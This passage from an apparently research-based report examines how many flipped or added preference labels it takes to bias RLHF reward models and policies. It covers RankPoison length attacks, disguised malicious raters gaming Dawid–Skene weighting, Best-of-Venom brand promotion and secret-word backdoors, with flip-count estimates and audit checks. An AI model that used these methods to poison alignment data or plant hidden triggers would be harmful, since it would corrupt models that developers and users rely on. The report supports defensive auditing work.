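The weight reduces the damage only partly. Neither s nor the tanh term can be negative, so the weight cannot fall below 0.5. A unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88, so a perfectly split one has 57% as much influence, and the lone rater's comparison has 63%. Huang and colleagues give a real case in which four raters split 2–2 over two lists of ways to keep food warm. RGPO labeled one list the winner and kept the comparison.

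The trained model performed worse without the floor. When Huang and colleagues used s directly as the weight, so that an even split got no weight, the model won 35.5% of its length-adjusted comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2. With the tanh formula, it won 38.3%. A developer who wanted more protection from contested labels might have to accept a less helpful model.

RGPO's main test used MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters, with an average of about 184 labels per rater. The table shows results for the two models that Huang and colleagues trained with DPO on this data. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both measure how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

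| | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, DPO with RGPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |

Gains were larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. With SimPO, RGPO raised Qwen's AlpacaEval score from 73.1% to 80.1%. Most of the improvement for Llama with DPO came from the relabelling in step 2. The model scored 37.5% without the consistency weights, but only 35.8% without the Dawid–Skene labels. Dawid–Skene also classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote, so a trusted rater's votes can affect which comparisons stay in the training data.

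The second dataset is weaker evidence for weighting individual raters. Huang and colleagues describe 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2 as the work of six annotators, but HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters and does not identify them. The six "annotators" are positions in the list of labels. Many different people could have filled each position, so an auditor could not use the positions' reliability scores to find a bad rater. Scores also improved on this dataset, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the positions capture real differences in labelling.

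Huang and colleagues mention adversarial labels as a reason to estimate reliability, but they did not test RGPO against an attacker. They also used only helpfulness judgments, so their experiments do not show what a trusted rater could do to safety comparisons.

### Malicious workers with good records

Researchers have attacked Dawid–Skene directly, though on simpler tasks. In the main demonstration, *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) gave an attacker control of a few workers in a crowdsourcing project where every item had one of two labels. The attacker tried to maximise the number of items whose final label changed plus the sum of the malicious workers' estimated accuracies. The second term makes the workers look trustworthy and keeps their votes influential.

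To find the best labels for the malicious workers, the attacker runs Dawid–Skene on everyone's labels, adjusts the malicious ones in whatever direction improves the objective, and repeats. The malicious workers end up agreeing with the others on items where they cannot change the final label and disagreeing where they can. Changing a final label need not lower their scores, because Dawid–Skene measures accuracy against its own final labels. It counts the malicious workers' answers on that item as correct and the honest workers' answers as errors.

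This attacker knows the aggregation method and sees all the honest workers' labels. Miao and colleagues wanted to study the worst case, and suggest an attacker might eavesdrop on the traffic between workers and the platform. A person labelling comparisons for an AI company would normally know much less.

The attack did the most damage in a dataset where 64 honest workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. Two malicious workers who labelled 250 photographs each changed the results for more than 10% of the photographs (at least 213), even though each photograph had about eight honest labels on average. When malicious workers made up 27% of the workforce, they changed almost half the results. Workers who answered at random or always contradicted the consensus had very little effect in comparison.

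A third dataset, of 1,000 tweets, was much harder to attack. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, and the attack never changed more than about 2% of the results. The number of labels is probably not the only reason, since people may also find it easier to judge a tweet's tone than whether a smile is sincere.

Miao and colleagues then looked at workers' estimated accuracies when 5% of workers were malicious. The disguised workers scored high compared with the honest ones. Workers who always contradicted the consensus scored very low, and random ones scored about 0.5. When the attacker knew the honest labels for only 30% of the photographs, the disguised workers still scored high but changed fewer results.

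These figures count every changed result, including any that changed from wrong to right. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) make this criticism in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* and measure accuracy against the true answers instead. They compared eight ways of combining labels. In one of their attacks, which closely resembles the behaviour of a camouflaged rater, malicious workers answered honestly on most tasks and gave the wrong answer on a chosen 10% or 20%. The workers did not need to see anyone else's labels.

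Dawid–Skene had been one of the most robust methods against workers who lied about everything, but it was among the weakest against workers who lied only about the chosen tasks. As the share of malicious workers grew, overall accuracy rose because these workers supplied many correct labels, while accuracy on the chosen tasks fell. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the new workers were improving the data.

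Dawid–Skene eventually did better when the malicious workers chose a larger set of tasks, because more wrong answers made these workers easier to identify. A neural network method and a version of majority voting with penalties for unreliable workers resisted the targeted attack better. In these experiments, malicious workers made up at least 10% of the workforce, so the results do not show what a single malicious worker could do.

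In a 2023 follow-up, *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows how the platform combines labels. Their attacker designs the attack using a substitute method, such as Dawid–Skene, and hopes that it also works on the real one. The malicious workers can choose which items to label, so they can look for ones that honest workers disagree on.

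When the attacker knew all the honest labels, attacks planned on such substitutes changed between 11% and 55% of correct results on average, depending on the dataset. The malicious workers were only 3–6% of the workforce, but their share of the labels could be higher because each could label up to half of all the items. In the largest dataset, five malicious workers at that limit would supply about 20,800 labels, nearly as many as the 24,945 from all 176 honest workers. When the attacker knew the honest labels for only 30% of the items, the success rate was below 2% on all four datasets.

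Chen, Yang and colleagues also gave the workers ten questions with known answers. Their malicious workers scored higher than the honest average on two datasets (0.87 against 0.80, and 0.91 against 0.79) and lower on the other two (0.75 against 0.84, and 0.74 against 0.84). Workers who followed the strategy from *Attack under Disguise* did much worse than honest ones. A high Dawid–Skene score therefore does not guarantee a high score on an independent answer key, and an auditor who has both scores should compare them.

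Weighted averages of numerical ratings have the same weakness. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on methods that give more weight to raters whose ratings lie close to the average. It also tests two defences. One divides each item's raters into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages, so that one heavily weighted rater can distort only one group. The other estimates how much each rater influences the results and removes suspicious raters. Both reduced the errors substantially, but the median needs several ratings for each item.

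### When few raters see each comparison

The crowdsourcing datasets had between three and 20 honest labels per item. Preference datasets often have only one label per comparison, in which case Dawid–Skene has no other raters' labels to compare it with. If the procedure starts from the votes, each rater's labels match its initial guesses, so it estimates every rater's accuracy at 100% and the estimates never change. RGPO would also treat each of these comparisons as unanimous, because the only voter has the entire share in step 4, whatever their reliability score. A flipped label would therefore get the maximum weight of 0.88. The method would not catch a malicious rater, but it also would not give that rater more influence than anyone else.

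If a developer estimates each rater's reliability on a small set of shared comparisons and uses it to weight the loss on the rest, a malicious rater could earn a high weight by labelling the shared comparisons honestly, then flip labels on comparisons that nobody else rates. Among comparisons that the reward model cannot tell apart, it will score the worse answer higher once the labels favouring that answer hold more than half the total weight, even if they are fewer than half the labels. The table shows the share of labels that must be flipped for this to happen, assuming an estimated reliability of 0.95 for the malicious rater and 0.70 for honest raters.

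| How the developer weights the loss | Honest labels all favour the better answer | 80% of honest labels favour the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 38% |
| In proportion to estimated accuracy | 42% | 31% |
| By log(q/(1−q)) | 22% | 15% |

No published account describes a developer using the weights in the last row on singly labelled comparisons, but a developer might well borrow them because they are the correct weights for combining votes on the same comparison. In a small category that few people label, the difference between 50% and 22% could determine whether one rater is enough.

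With three or four labels per comparison, the result depends on how accurate the honest raters seem to be, which can be estimated roughly from published agreement rates. If all raters are equally accurate and make independent errors, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters implies an accuracy of about 84%, and the 62.4% agreement on helpfulness in BeaverTails implies about 75%. A rater whose accuracy is estimated at 95% would outvote two of the BeaverTails raters (a weight of 2.94 against 2.19) but not two of the InstructGPT raters (2.94 against 3.26). Weighting seems most dangerous where honest raters disagree most, because their votes then get little weight.

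It may be hard for a malicious rater to reach 0.95 in such a project, because nobody can predict the majority's choice every time when honest raters often disagree. Someone who only matches the average rater gets an average weight, and each flip that loses the vote lowers the rater's agreement score. To predict the majority better, the rater could ask a language model which answer most people would prefer. In MultiPref, RGPO put most raters between 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.646. A rater far above that range might attract attention, although a developer would be more likely to praise such a rater than to investigate.

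A malicious rater would rarely see other people's labels, which seriously hinders attacks that depend on finding close votes. It is less of a problem for the targeted attack that Tahmasebian and colleagues tested, where the attacker decides in advance what to corrupt. An attacker who wants to promote a particular kind of answer can recognise it on the screen without knowing how the others voted, and some of the labels they flip will be on comparisons where the honest votes are divided.

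Weighting also reduces the influence of honest raters with unusual views. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a single underlying preference, which they describe as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. A rater who sincerely and consistently disagrees with the majority still gets a low score. If that rater belongs to the group most likely to notice a certain kind of harm, the method gives less weight to the votes that could have stopped a malicious rater in that area.

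An auditor can measure a rater's influence directly if the developer has kept the raw labels and the rater identifiers. The auditor removes one person's labels, runs the estimation again and counts how many inferred labels change for each kind of comparison. Removing a rater with many labels will change more of them, so the auditor has to compare the count with those of raters who did a similar amount of work. Changes that all favour the same kind of answer deserve a closer look, even if the rater has the highest reliability score in the project.

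## How many flips bias a reward model

Agreement weighting can make a trusted rater's flip count two or three times as much as an honest label. The damage this does depends on how many flips it takes to bias a reward model. In published experiments, that number ranged from about 90 to more than 16,000, largely because the attackers had different goals.

In all of them, every comparison had the same weight in training. To relate the results to one person, an auditor can use this formula:

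poisoning rate = the rater's share of all comparisons × the share of their own labels that they flip.

For the prolific rater described earlier, with 4% of the data and one flip in twenty, this gives only 0.2%.

### Longer answers from 5% of the labels

Wang and colleagues wanted a model that writes longer answers without becoming noticeably more harmful. They tested their attack, RankPoison, on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. The comparisons came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University, and the researchers used only its labels for harmlessness. RankPoison chooses which labels to flip in three steps:

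1. Find the comparisons in which raters preferred the shorter answer.
2. Score both answers with a reward model trained on clean data. Keep the comparisons with the smallest margins, up to 25% of the whole training set.
3. Among these, flip the comparisons with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the training set.

Step 2, the quality filter, picks near-ties, meaning pairs that the clean reward model scores as about equally harmful. The new reward model learns little about harm from a flipped near-tie, but step 3 ensures that it learns a lot about length. The filter is fairly loose. If raters preferred the shorter answer in about half of all comparisons, it keeps about half of the candidates.

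For comparison, the researchers also flipped 5% of the labels, chosen at random from the candidates in step 1. These flips favoured longer answers too, so the difference between the two attacks comes from steps 2 and 3. The table shows the results after PPO training. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| | Clean data | Random flips | RankPoison |
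|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Test pairs where the reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

A modest change in the reward model's scores was enough for RankPoison to make the policy's average answer 36% longer. The clean reward model tended to score shorter answers higher, and poisoning left it almost neutral on length, with no overall preference for long answers.

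RankPoison increased harmful answers by about a third, although it lowered the reward model's accuracy by only one percentage point. Random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers and left that accuracy almost unchanged. An auditor who tested only the reward models' accuracy would probably have passed both, and would have judged the more harmful one to be safer. A test of helpfulness would not have revealed the attack either. GPT-4 rated the RankPoison model's answers more helpful on 17.8% of questions and the clean model's on 11.6%, with ties on the rest.

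RankPoison also worked on the larger LLaMA-13B, where it produced longer answers on 73.7% of prompts and raised the share of harmful answers only from 4.7% to 5.4%. On the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset, it lengthened the average answer from 42 to 55 tokens, while random flips had no effect on length. The method can also serve goals other than length. Flipping 5% of the labels towards answers with more exclamation marks raised the frequency of exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76.3%. The researchers also tried a version with a trigger word. They tested a defence that deletes the examples with the highest loss, and it weakened the attack without stopping it.

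### What one rater could do with this attack

Wang and colleagues describe PKU-SafeRLHF as a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, but do not say how many they trained on. If they used nearly all of them, 5% is about 16,500 flips. A later version of the dataset has only 73,907 comparisons, so 5% would be about 3,700 flips.

The researchers also tried rates of 1%, 3%, 10% and 20%. At 1%, or about 3,300 flips, the attack failed, and the poisoned model gave the longer answer on fewer than half of the prompts. The lowest rate that worked was 3%, or about 9,900 flips. Above 5%, the effect weakened. At 20%, the attacker has to flip four-fifths of the comparisons that pass the quality filter, so many of the flipped comparisons are between answers of similar length.

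The true threshold may be less sharp than these results suggest. Using *PoisonBench*, a benchmark of such attacks, Fu et al. (2025) found a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and the effect, which suggests that the effect grows gradually. A flip rate that fails Wang and colleagues' test could still have a small effect. Fu et al. also found that larger models are not always more resistant.

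A single rater who does 4% of the work would fall well short of a 3% poisoning rate. This rater labels 13,200 of the 330,000 comparisons. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, only about 660 of RankPoison's 16,500 targets will be among them. Flipping all 660 gives a poisoning rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% rate that failed. To reach 3%, or 9,900 flips, the rater would have to flip three-quarters of everything they label, which would be too many to hide.

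Agreement weighting would not close this gap. Under the steepest scheme in the previous section, a rater with an estimated accuracy of 0.95 has about 3.5 times the weight of a rater at 0.70. The 660 flips would then count as roughly 2,300, still fewer than the 3,300 that failed. This rough conversion suggests that one trusted rater could not make a model's answers longer in general without labelling far more than 4% of the data.

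Unlike the attacker in the experiment, a rater sees only part of the dataset and has no clean reward model for finding near-ties. The attack may still work without one. In one test, the researchers replaced the clean reward model with BeaverDam-7B, a public model that detects harmful answers, and the attack worked slightly better, with longer answers on 75.7% of prompts. In another, they left out the quality filter. The average answer grew to 116 tokens, but harmful answers rose to 16.7%. A rater who cannot estimate margins could therefore still push the model towards longer answers, but would do more visible damage to its safety.

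### A lower bound on the number of flips

Experiments can show that a given number of flips is enough, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a minimum number of flips needed for a simplified form of DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on comparisons.

They assume a log-linear policy. Each answer has a fixed list of features ψ, the model has a list of weights θ, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ·ψ). Let θ₀ be the weights before DPO, and let d be the winning answer's features minus the losing answer's. The loss for an honest label is then −log σ(m), where

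m = β (θ − θ₀) · d.

The gradient of this loss is −β σ(−m) d. If a rater flips the label, the loss becomes −log σ(−m) and the gradient becomes β σ(m) d. The flip therefore changes the gradient by

β σ(m) d + β σ(−m) d = β d,

because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1. The weights θ have dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same fixed vector at every stage of training.

Now suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights θ†. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, added up over the whole dataset. Training settles at θ† only if the gradient there is zero, so the shifts from all the flips must add up to −g. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so d is no longer than 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. It follows that

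number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the attacker is content to leave a gradient of length ε at the target, the minimum falls to (‖g‖ − ε) / (2β).

Take a model with a single feature, which is 1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. Its training data contains 1,000 comparisons of a long answer with a short one, and honest raters preferred the long answer in 400. Before DPO the model had no preference, and there is no extra penalty on the weights. Clean training gives the long answer a 40% chance of winning. The attacker wants 60%. At that target, the gradient has length

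2β (600 × 0.6 − 400 × 0.4) = 400β,

so the attacker needs at least 400β / 2β = 200 flips. In this case 200 is also enough, because it raises the number of labels for the long answer from 400 to 600. The value of β makes no difference here, since it scales the target gradient and the shifts equally.

The number of flips an attacker needs grows with the number of comparisons relevant to their goal. With 10,000 comparisons of long and short answers in the same proportions, the attacker needs 2,000 flips. But if only 100 of the 10,000 comparisons are between a long and a short answer, 20 flips are enough, and the poisoning rate is 0.2%. One rater who labels 4% of the dataset could make all 20 flips by flipping one in twenty of their labels, provided they were assigned those 20 comparisons. An auditor can therefore learn little about a narrow attack from the percentage of labels flipped across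 the whole dataset.

The bound can be much too low. If the feature in the example were 0.5 for long answers and −0.5 for short ones, the formula would give 100 flips, but the attacker would still need 200. The bound also treats all flips as pushing in the same direction. Yang and colleagues show that when the flips' directions differ, the combined shift can be much smaller. If the target gradient is ten times as long as the shift from a single flip, ten flips could be enough when they all point the same way, but it takes at least 100 when they are at right angles.

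An attacker can flip only existing comparisons, and there may be no set of them that adds up to the required shift. Checking whether such a set exists is computationally hard in general. The bound also applies to only one exact set of target weights. An attacker who just wants longer answers could accept many sets of weights and would choose the one that takes the fewest flips, so the bound for any one of them could overstate the number needed.

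Real language models are not log-linear. In a neural network, the shift a flip causes changes as the weights change, so the proof no longer gives a minimum number of flips for all of training. The argument still applies to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, with β replaced by 1. But it covers only the reward model, and PPO could strengthen or weaken the effect on the policy.

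Yang and colleagues tested two algorithms for finding the flips on small samples of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), whose comparisons come from Reddit votes. In one test, they chose seven of 50 comparisons, calculated the target that flipping them would produce, and gave the algorithms only that target. Both algorithms found all seven. In another test, they hid ten flips among 401 comparisons. These results show that an attacker with full information can find a small set of flips when one exists, but not that seven or ten flips could produce a bias the attacker had chosen beforehand.

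### Getting the same effect with fewer flips

In the log-linear calculation, any two sets of flips whose shifts have the same sum have the same effect, so an attacker can replace a large set with a smaller one. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, use this idea to reduce the number of flips in an existing attack. They treat the model's features as fixed, search for the smallest set of label changes that preserves the sum, and round the result because a single label cannot be partly flipped.

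The method works best when there are many more comparisons than features, since many different sets of flips then have the same sum. In synthetic tests, it began to reduce the number of flips needed when the dataset had about five times as many comparisons as the model had features. It gave no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons with models that had 3,072 to 5,120 features.

Kusaka and colleagues applied the method to RankPoison at a rate of 5%, using DPO and the later version of PKU-SafeRLHF. It removed 8% to 13% of the flips, depending on the model. For Llama-2-7B, the number fell from about 3,700 to 3,300, and the poisoned model's answers were still 29% longer than the clean model's. On Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the method cut the flips for Llama-2-7B by 30%, from about 8,000 to 5,600, and the poisoned model's answers were 87% longer than the clean model's instead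 of 108% longer. For Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, a similar cut halved the increase in length.

So RankPoison's counts are not minimums, but this method reduces them by less than a third. It also requires the features of every comparison in the dataset, which a rater would not have. A developer has them and could use the method to estimate how far an untrusted person with a given number of labels might move the reward model.

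### Adding comparisons instead of flipping labels

Some attackers can add comparisons to a dataset, for example by contributing to a public collection that developers download. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many additions would force a model to adopt a policy the attacker chooses. It assumes the attacker knows the whole dataset and can write a pair of answers with any required difference in features.

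For a reward model that adds up weighted features, they prove that the attacker can always succeed with about

(2n‖ω‖ + λ‖ω‖²) / 0.28

additions. Here n is the number of clean comparisons, ω is the list of reward weights that produces the target policy, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. With 10,000 clean comparisons, weights of total length 1 and a negligible penalty, the formula gives about 72,000 additions, more than seven times the original dataset.

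The theorem shows that a number of additions proportional to the size of the dataset is enough for an attacker, but a better attack might need far fewer. Yang and colleagues take this work to mean that an attacker needs that many, which the theorem does not prove. Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum for DPO, but their formula subtracts n from a quantity that does not depend on n, so in a large dataset the result is negative and rules nothing out.

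For a broad bias, the number of labels an attacker needs could still plausibly grow in proportion to the dataset. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, an attacker who can only add labels for long answers needs 500 of them to reach 60% (900 out of 1,500). With 10,000 comparisons, the attacker needs 5,000. In the smaller dataset, flipping 200 labels has the same effect as adding 500, because each flip also removes an honest label. A rater who can flip labels therefore has more influence per comparison than an attacker who can only add similar ones.

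However, an attacker who writes the answers can have a much more specific goal. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company or group positively or negatively. Their six targets included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They used Google's PaLM 2 to write replies that closely resembled the originals but mentioned the target. They then added comparisons that ranked replies mentioning the target with the desired sentiment above ordinary replies, and ordinary replies above those mentioning it with the opposite sentiment.

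They added 3,500 comparisons to the 349,000 in SHP (1%) and 2,000 to the 44,000 in part of Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). The reward models had 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often they scored a planted reply higher than the original reply that people had preferred.

| Dataset and sentiment | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
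| Anthropic, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

The change is smaller on SHP because the clean reward model already preferred most of the planted replies, perhaps because PaLM 2 wrote better than the average Reddit user. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% and 73% on the two datasets.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter policy with Best-of-N. The policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the policy learned to imitate it. They repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. With positive sentiment, all six targets on Anthropic's data and four of the six on SHP appeared in at least 95% of answers, often where they were irrelevant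 to the question. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and five attacks ended at 3% or less.

These results also depended on planted replies in the examples that the policy imitated before Best-of-N began, where they made up 5.1% of the SHP examples and 2.3% of Anthropic's. A reward model can pick an answer that praises Coca-Cola only if the policy writes one. Every attack succeeded when the policy mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers before Best-of-N, and the researchers conclude that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for names the policy already uses often.

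A rater who only chooses between two answers has neither of these powers. They could favour a brand whenever it appears, but in most datasets it would appear rarely. The results are more relevant to raters who also write or edit the answers.

### Promoting a single answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the smallest number of flips in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. Their attacker can only flip labels, and wants the reward model to give one chosen answer a high score. They consider attackers who sign up as annotators or bribe existing ones.

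The language-model experiment used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 comparisons and a reward model based on LLaMA-7B. To make the task difficult, the researchers targeted the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest. The attack looks for comparisons in which the losing answer resembles the target, either in its score or in the model's internal representation of it, and flips the closest matches. Flipping 0.3% of the comparisons, or about 90, made the target score at least as high as every other answer in the test. The reverse attack, which lowers the score of the best answer, worked at the same rate. Accuracy on other comparisons barely changed. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

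Changing the policy took more flips. The researchers chose another answer at random, which the clean policy selected less than 1% of the time. After they flipped 1% of the labels, or about 300, the policy selected it 93% of the time. After they flipped 5%, or about 1,500, the policy selected it 99% of the time.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low numbers to repetition in the dataset. It draws on a fairly small set of prompts and answers, so it contains many near-copies of the target, and each flip in favour of a copy also helps the target. This fits the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which flips are most powerful when their shifts point in the same direction. The same kind of attack needed far more flips where the data was less repetitive. In three simulated robot tasks with comparisons between sequences of movements, flipping 10% of the labels succeeded about 90% of the time on one task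 and just over 50% on the other two.

One rater could easily make 90 flips. A rater with 4% of the 30,000 comparisons labels 1,200, so 90 flips would be 7.5% of their work. But the rater has to be assigned suitable comparisons. If the developer assigns the work at random, the dataset would need to contain about 2,250 of these for the rater to receive 90. Wu and colleagues do not say how many near-copies their targets had.

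Random assignment offers less protection when raters write their own prompts, as they did in Anthropic's early collection. A malicious rater could ask the same question repeatedly and each time choose the response closest to the answer they want to promote. No published experiment tests this, but an auditor can look for it by counting near-identical prompts for each rater.

### The experiments side by side

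The table lists the main attacks without triggers. Its counts are of corrupted comparisons across the whole dataset and assume equal weights.

| Study | Goal | Model | Data | Attacker's knowledge | Rate | Count | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | LLaMA-7B with PPO | PKU-SafeRLHF, 330,000 comparisons | All comparisons and a clean reward model | 5% | About 16,500 flips | Longer answers on 73.1% of prompts |
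| Kusaka and colleagues | Longer answers with fewer flips | Llama-2-7B with DPO | PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 comparisons | All comparisons and their features | 4.5% | About 3,300 flips | Answers 29% longer |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Longer answers with fewer flips | Llama-2-7B with DPO | Anthropic, 160,800 comparisons | All comparisons and their features | 3.5% | About 5,600 flips | Answers 87% longer |
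| Yang and colleagues | Reach a target known to need few flips | Log-linear DPO | SHP sample, 50 comparisons | All comparisons and their features | 14% | 7 flips | Algorithms found all seven flips |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Positive mentions of a chosen name | FLAN-T5 with Best-of-N | SHP, 349,000 comparisons | Enough clean data to write similar replies | 1% | 3,500 additions | Four of six names in at least 95% of answers |
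| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Positive mentions of a chosen name | FLAN-T5 with Best-of-N | Anthropic helpfulness, 44,000 comparisons | Enough clean data to write similar replies | 4.6% | 2,000 additions | All six names in at least 95% of answers |
| Wu and colleagues | High score for one bad answer | LLaMA-7B reward model | PKU-SafeRLHF, 30,000 comparisons | All comparisons and a clean reward model | 0.3% | About 90 flips | 100% success |
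| Wu and colleagues | Policy selects one chosen answer | LLaMA-7B after RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF, 30,000 comparisons | All comparisons and a clean reward model | 1% | About 300 flips | 93% success |

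## How many corrupted comparisons plant a trigger

An attacker who wants longer answers in general has to outweigh honest labels across much of the dataset. Using a secret trigger word avoids most of this conflict. If no honest rater uses the word, every comparison containing it comes from the attacker, who can label them all consistently. The attacker still has to train the reward model to favour the behaviour when the word appears, and then get the policy to learn it. In the main experiment, the second step took about ten times as many comparisons as the first.

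### A secret word in the reward model

Rando and Tramèr ran their secret-word attack on about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data in which workers judged harmlessness. In a random share of these, they added the word to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer was marked as the winner. They trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on about 2,200 other comparisons, with and without the word.

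The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people had preferred.

| Corrupted comparisons | 7B, clean prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, clean prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% (about 430) | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% (about 1,280) | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
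| 4% (about 1,700) | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The paper's text once gives the rate for 212 comparisons as 0.05%, but the count and the results tables both imply 0.5%.

If a trigger reversed every judgment the reward model made on clean prompts, the model would score 100 − 73.3 = 26.7% on triggered prompts. With 212 corrupted comparisons, the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts had fallen two-thirds of the way to that score, and with 10% of comparisons corrupted, the reversal was almost complete. Accuracy on clean prompts barely changed at any corruption rate, so an auditor who tested the reward model only on ordinary prompts would have found nothing wrong.

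The attacker did not need to choose the comparisons carefully. Corrupting the pairs that a clean reward model rated furthest apart in harmfulness worked slightly worse than random choice at a rate of 0.5%, with 49.1% accuracy on triggered prompts, and better than random choice at 3%, with 29.0% accuracy. Six other triggers, one of them a single token long, gave results similar to those for the original word. A rater who wrote the prompts could therefore have used almost any request.

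The number of corrupted comparisons also affected how strongly the reward model preferred harmful answers. At higher corruption rates, the pairs it ranked most confidently on clean prompts tended to become the ones it reversed most confidently when the trigger was present. Accuracy alone does not measure this change, which may matter in the next stage of training.

### From the reward model to the policy

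To test the whole pipeline, Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train 7B and 13B policies against the corrupted 7B reward models. Each policy answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The researchers then removed the trigger from the prompts, so that it could not influence the scores, and used a clean reward model to score the answers for harm.

The backdoor appeared in both policies when the poisoning rate reached 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons, and was stronger at 10%. Answers to clean prompts scored as well as before.

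The reward model's accuracy does not explain why the threshold was so high. At 4% corruption, the 7B reward model already scored the more harmful answer higher in about 70% of triggered comparisons, yet the policy still resisted the attack. At 5%, the policy produced harmful answers, although the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts had fallen only from 30.4% to 28.2%.

In principle, a small preference for harm could be enough. For the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀,

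π(harmful) / π(harmless) = [ π₀(harmful) / π₀(harmless) ] × e^((r(harmful) − r(harmless)) / β).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model scores the harmful answer 0.5 higher than the harmless one. The ratio of harmful to harmless answers then grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the starting model gave the harmful answer 1% of the time and the harmless one otherwise, the trained model would give the harmful answer about 60% of the time.

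PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy generates. If the policy starts by giving harmful answers to 1% of triggered prompts, one pass over 212 such prompts produces about two harmful answers to reinforce, while one pass over 2,100 produces about 21.

Rando and Tramèr give a similar explanation. A higher poisoning rate makes the reward model more confident and also puts more triggered prompts into PPO, so the policy has more chances to generate harmful answers and receive a high reward for them. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates some poisoning because it already has to tolerate frequent disagreement between honest raters.

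Two changes made the attack work at 3%, or about 1,280 comparisons. One was running PPO for two passes over the prompts instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. The other was corrupting only the most harmful conversations about murder. This worked well on prompts about murder but had only a limited effect on other harmful topics. Training on helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference.

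Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but more general. A model trained only to imitate the winning answers in the poisoned data did not learn a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. After PPO, the trigger worked on topics that the attacker had never corrupted.

Wang and colleagues also found that a more corrupted reward model does not always produce a more corrupted policy. In their attack without a trigger, they trained reward models for one, two or three passes over the same poisoned comparisons. The model trained for one pass favoured longer answers most often, but the policy trained with it wrote the shortest answers of the three. More passes of PPO made the attack more effective, as in the experiment with the secret word.

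### Conditions that the attack depends on

Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels for malicious choices and that the developer reuses the prompts from the comparisons during PPO. Both assumptions match their account of how Anthropic collected and used its 2022 data, but either may be false for other developers.

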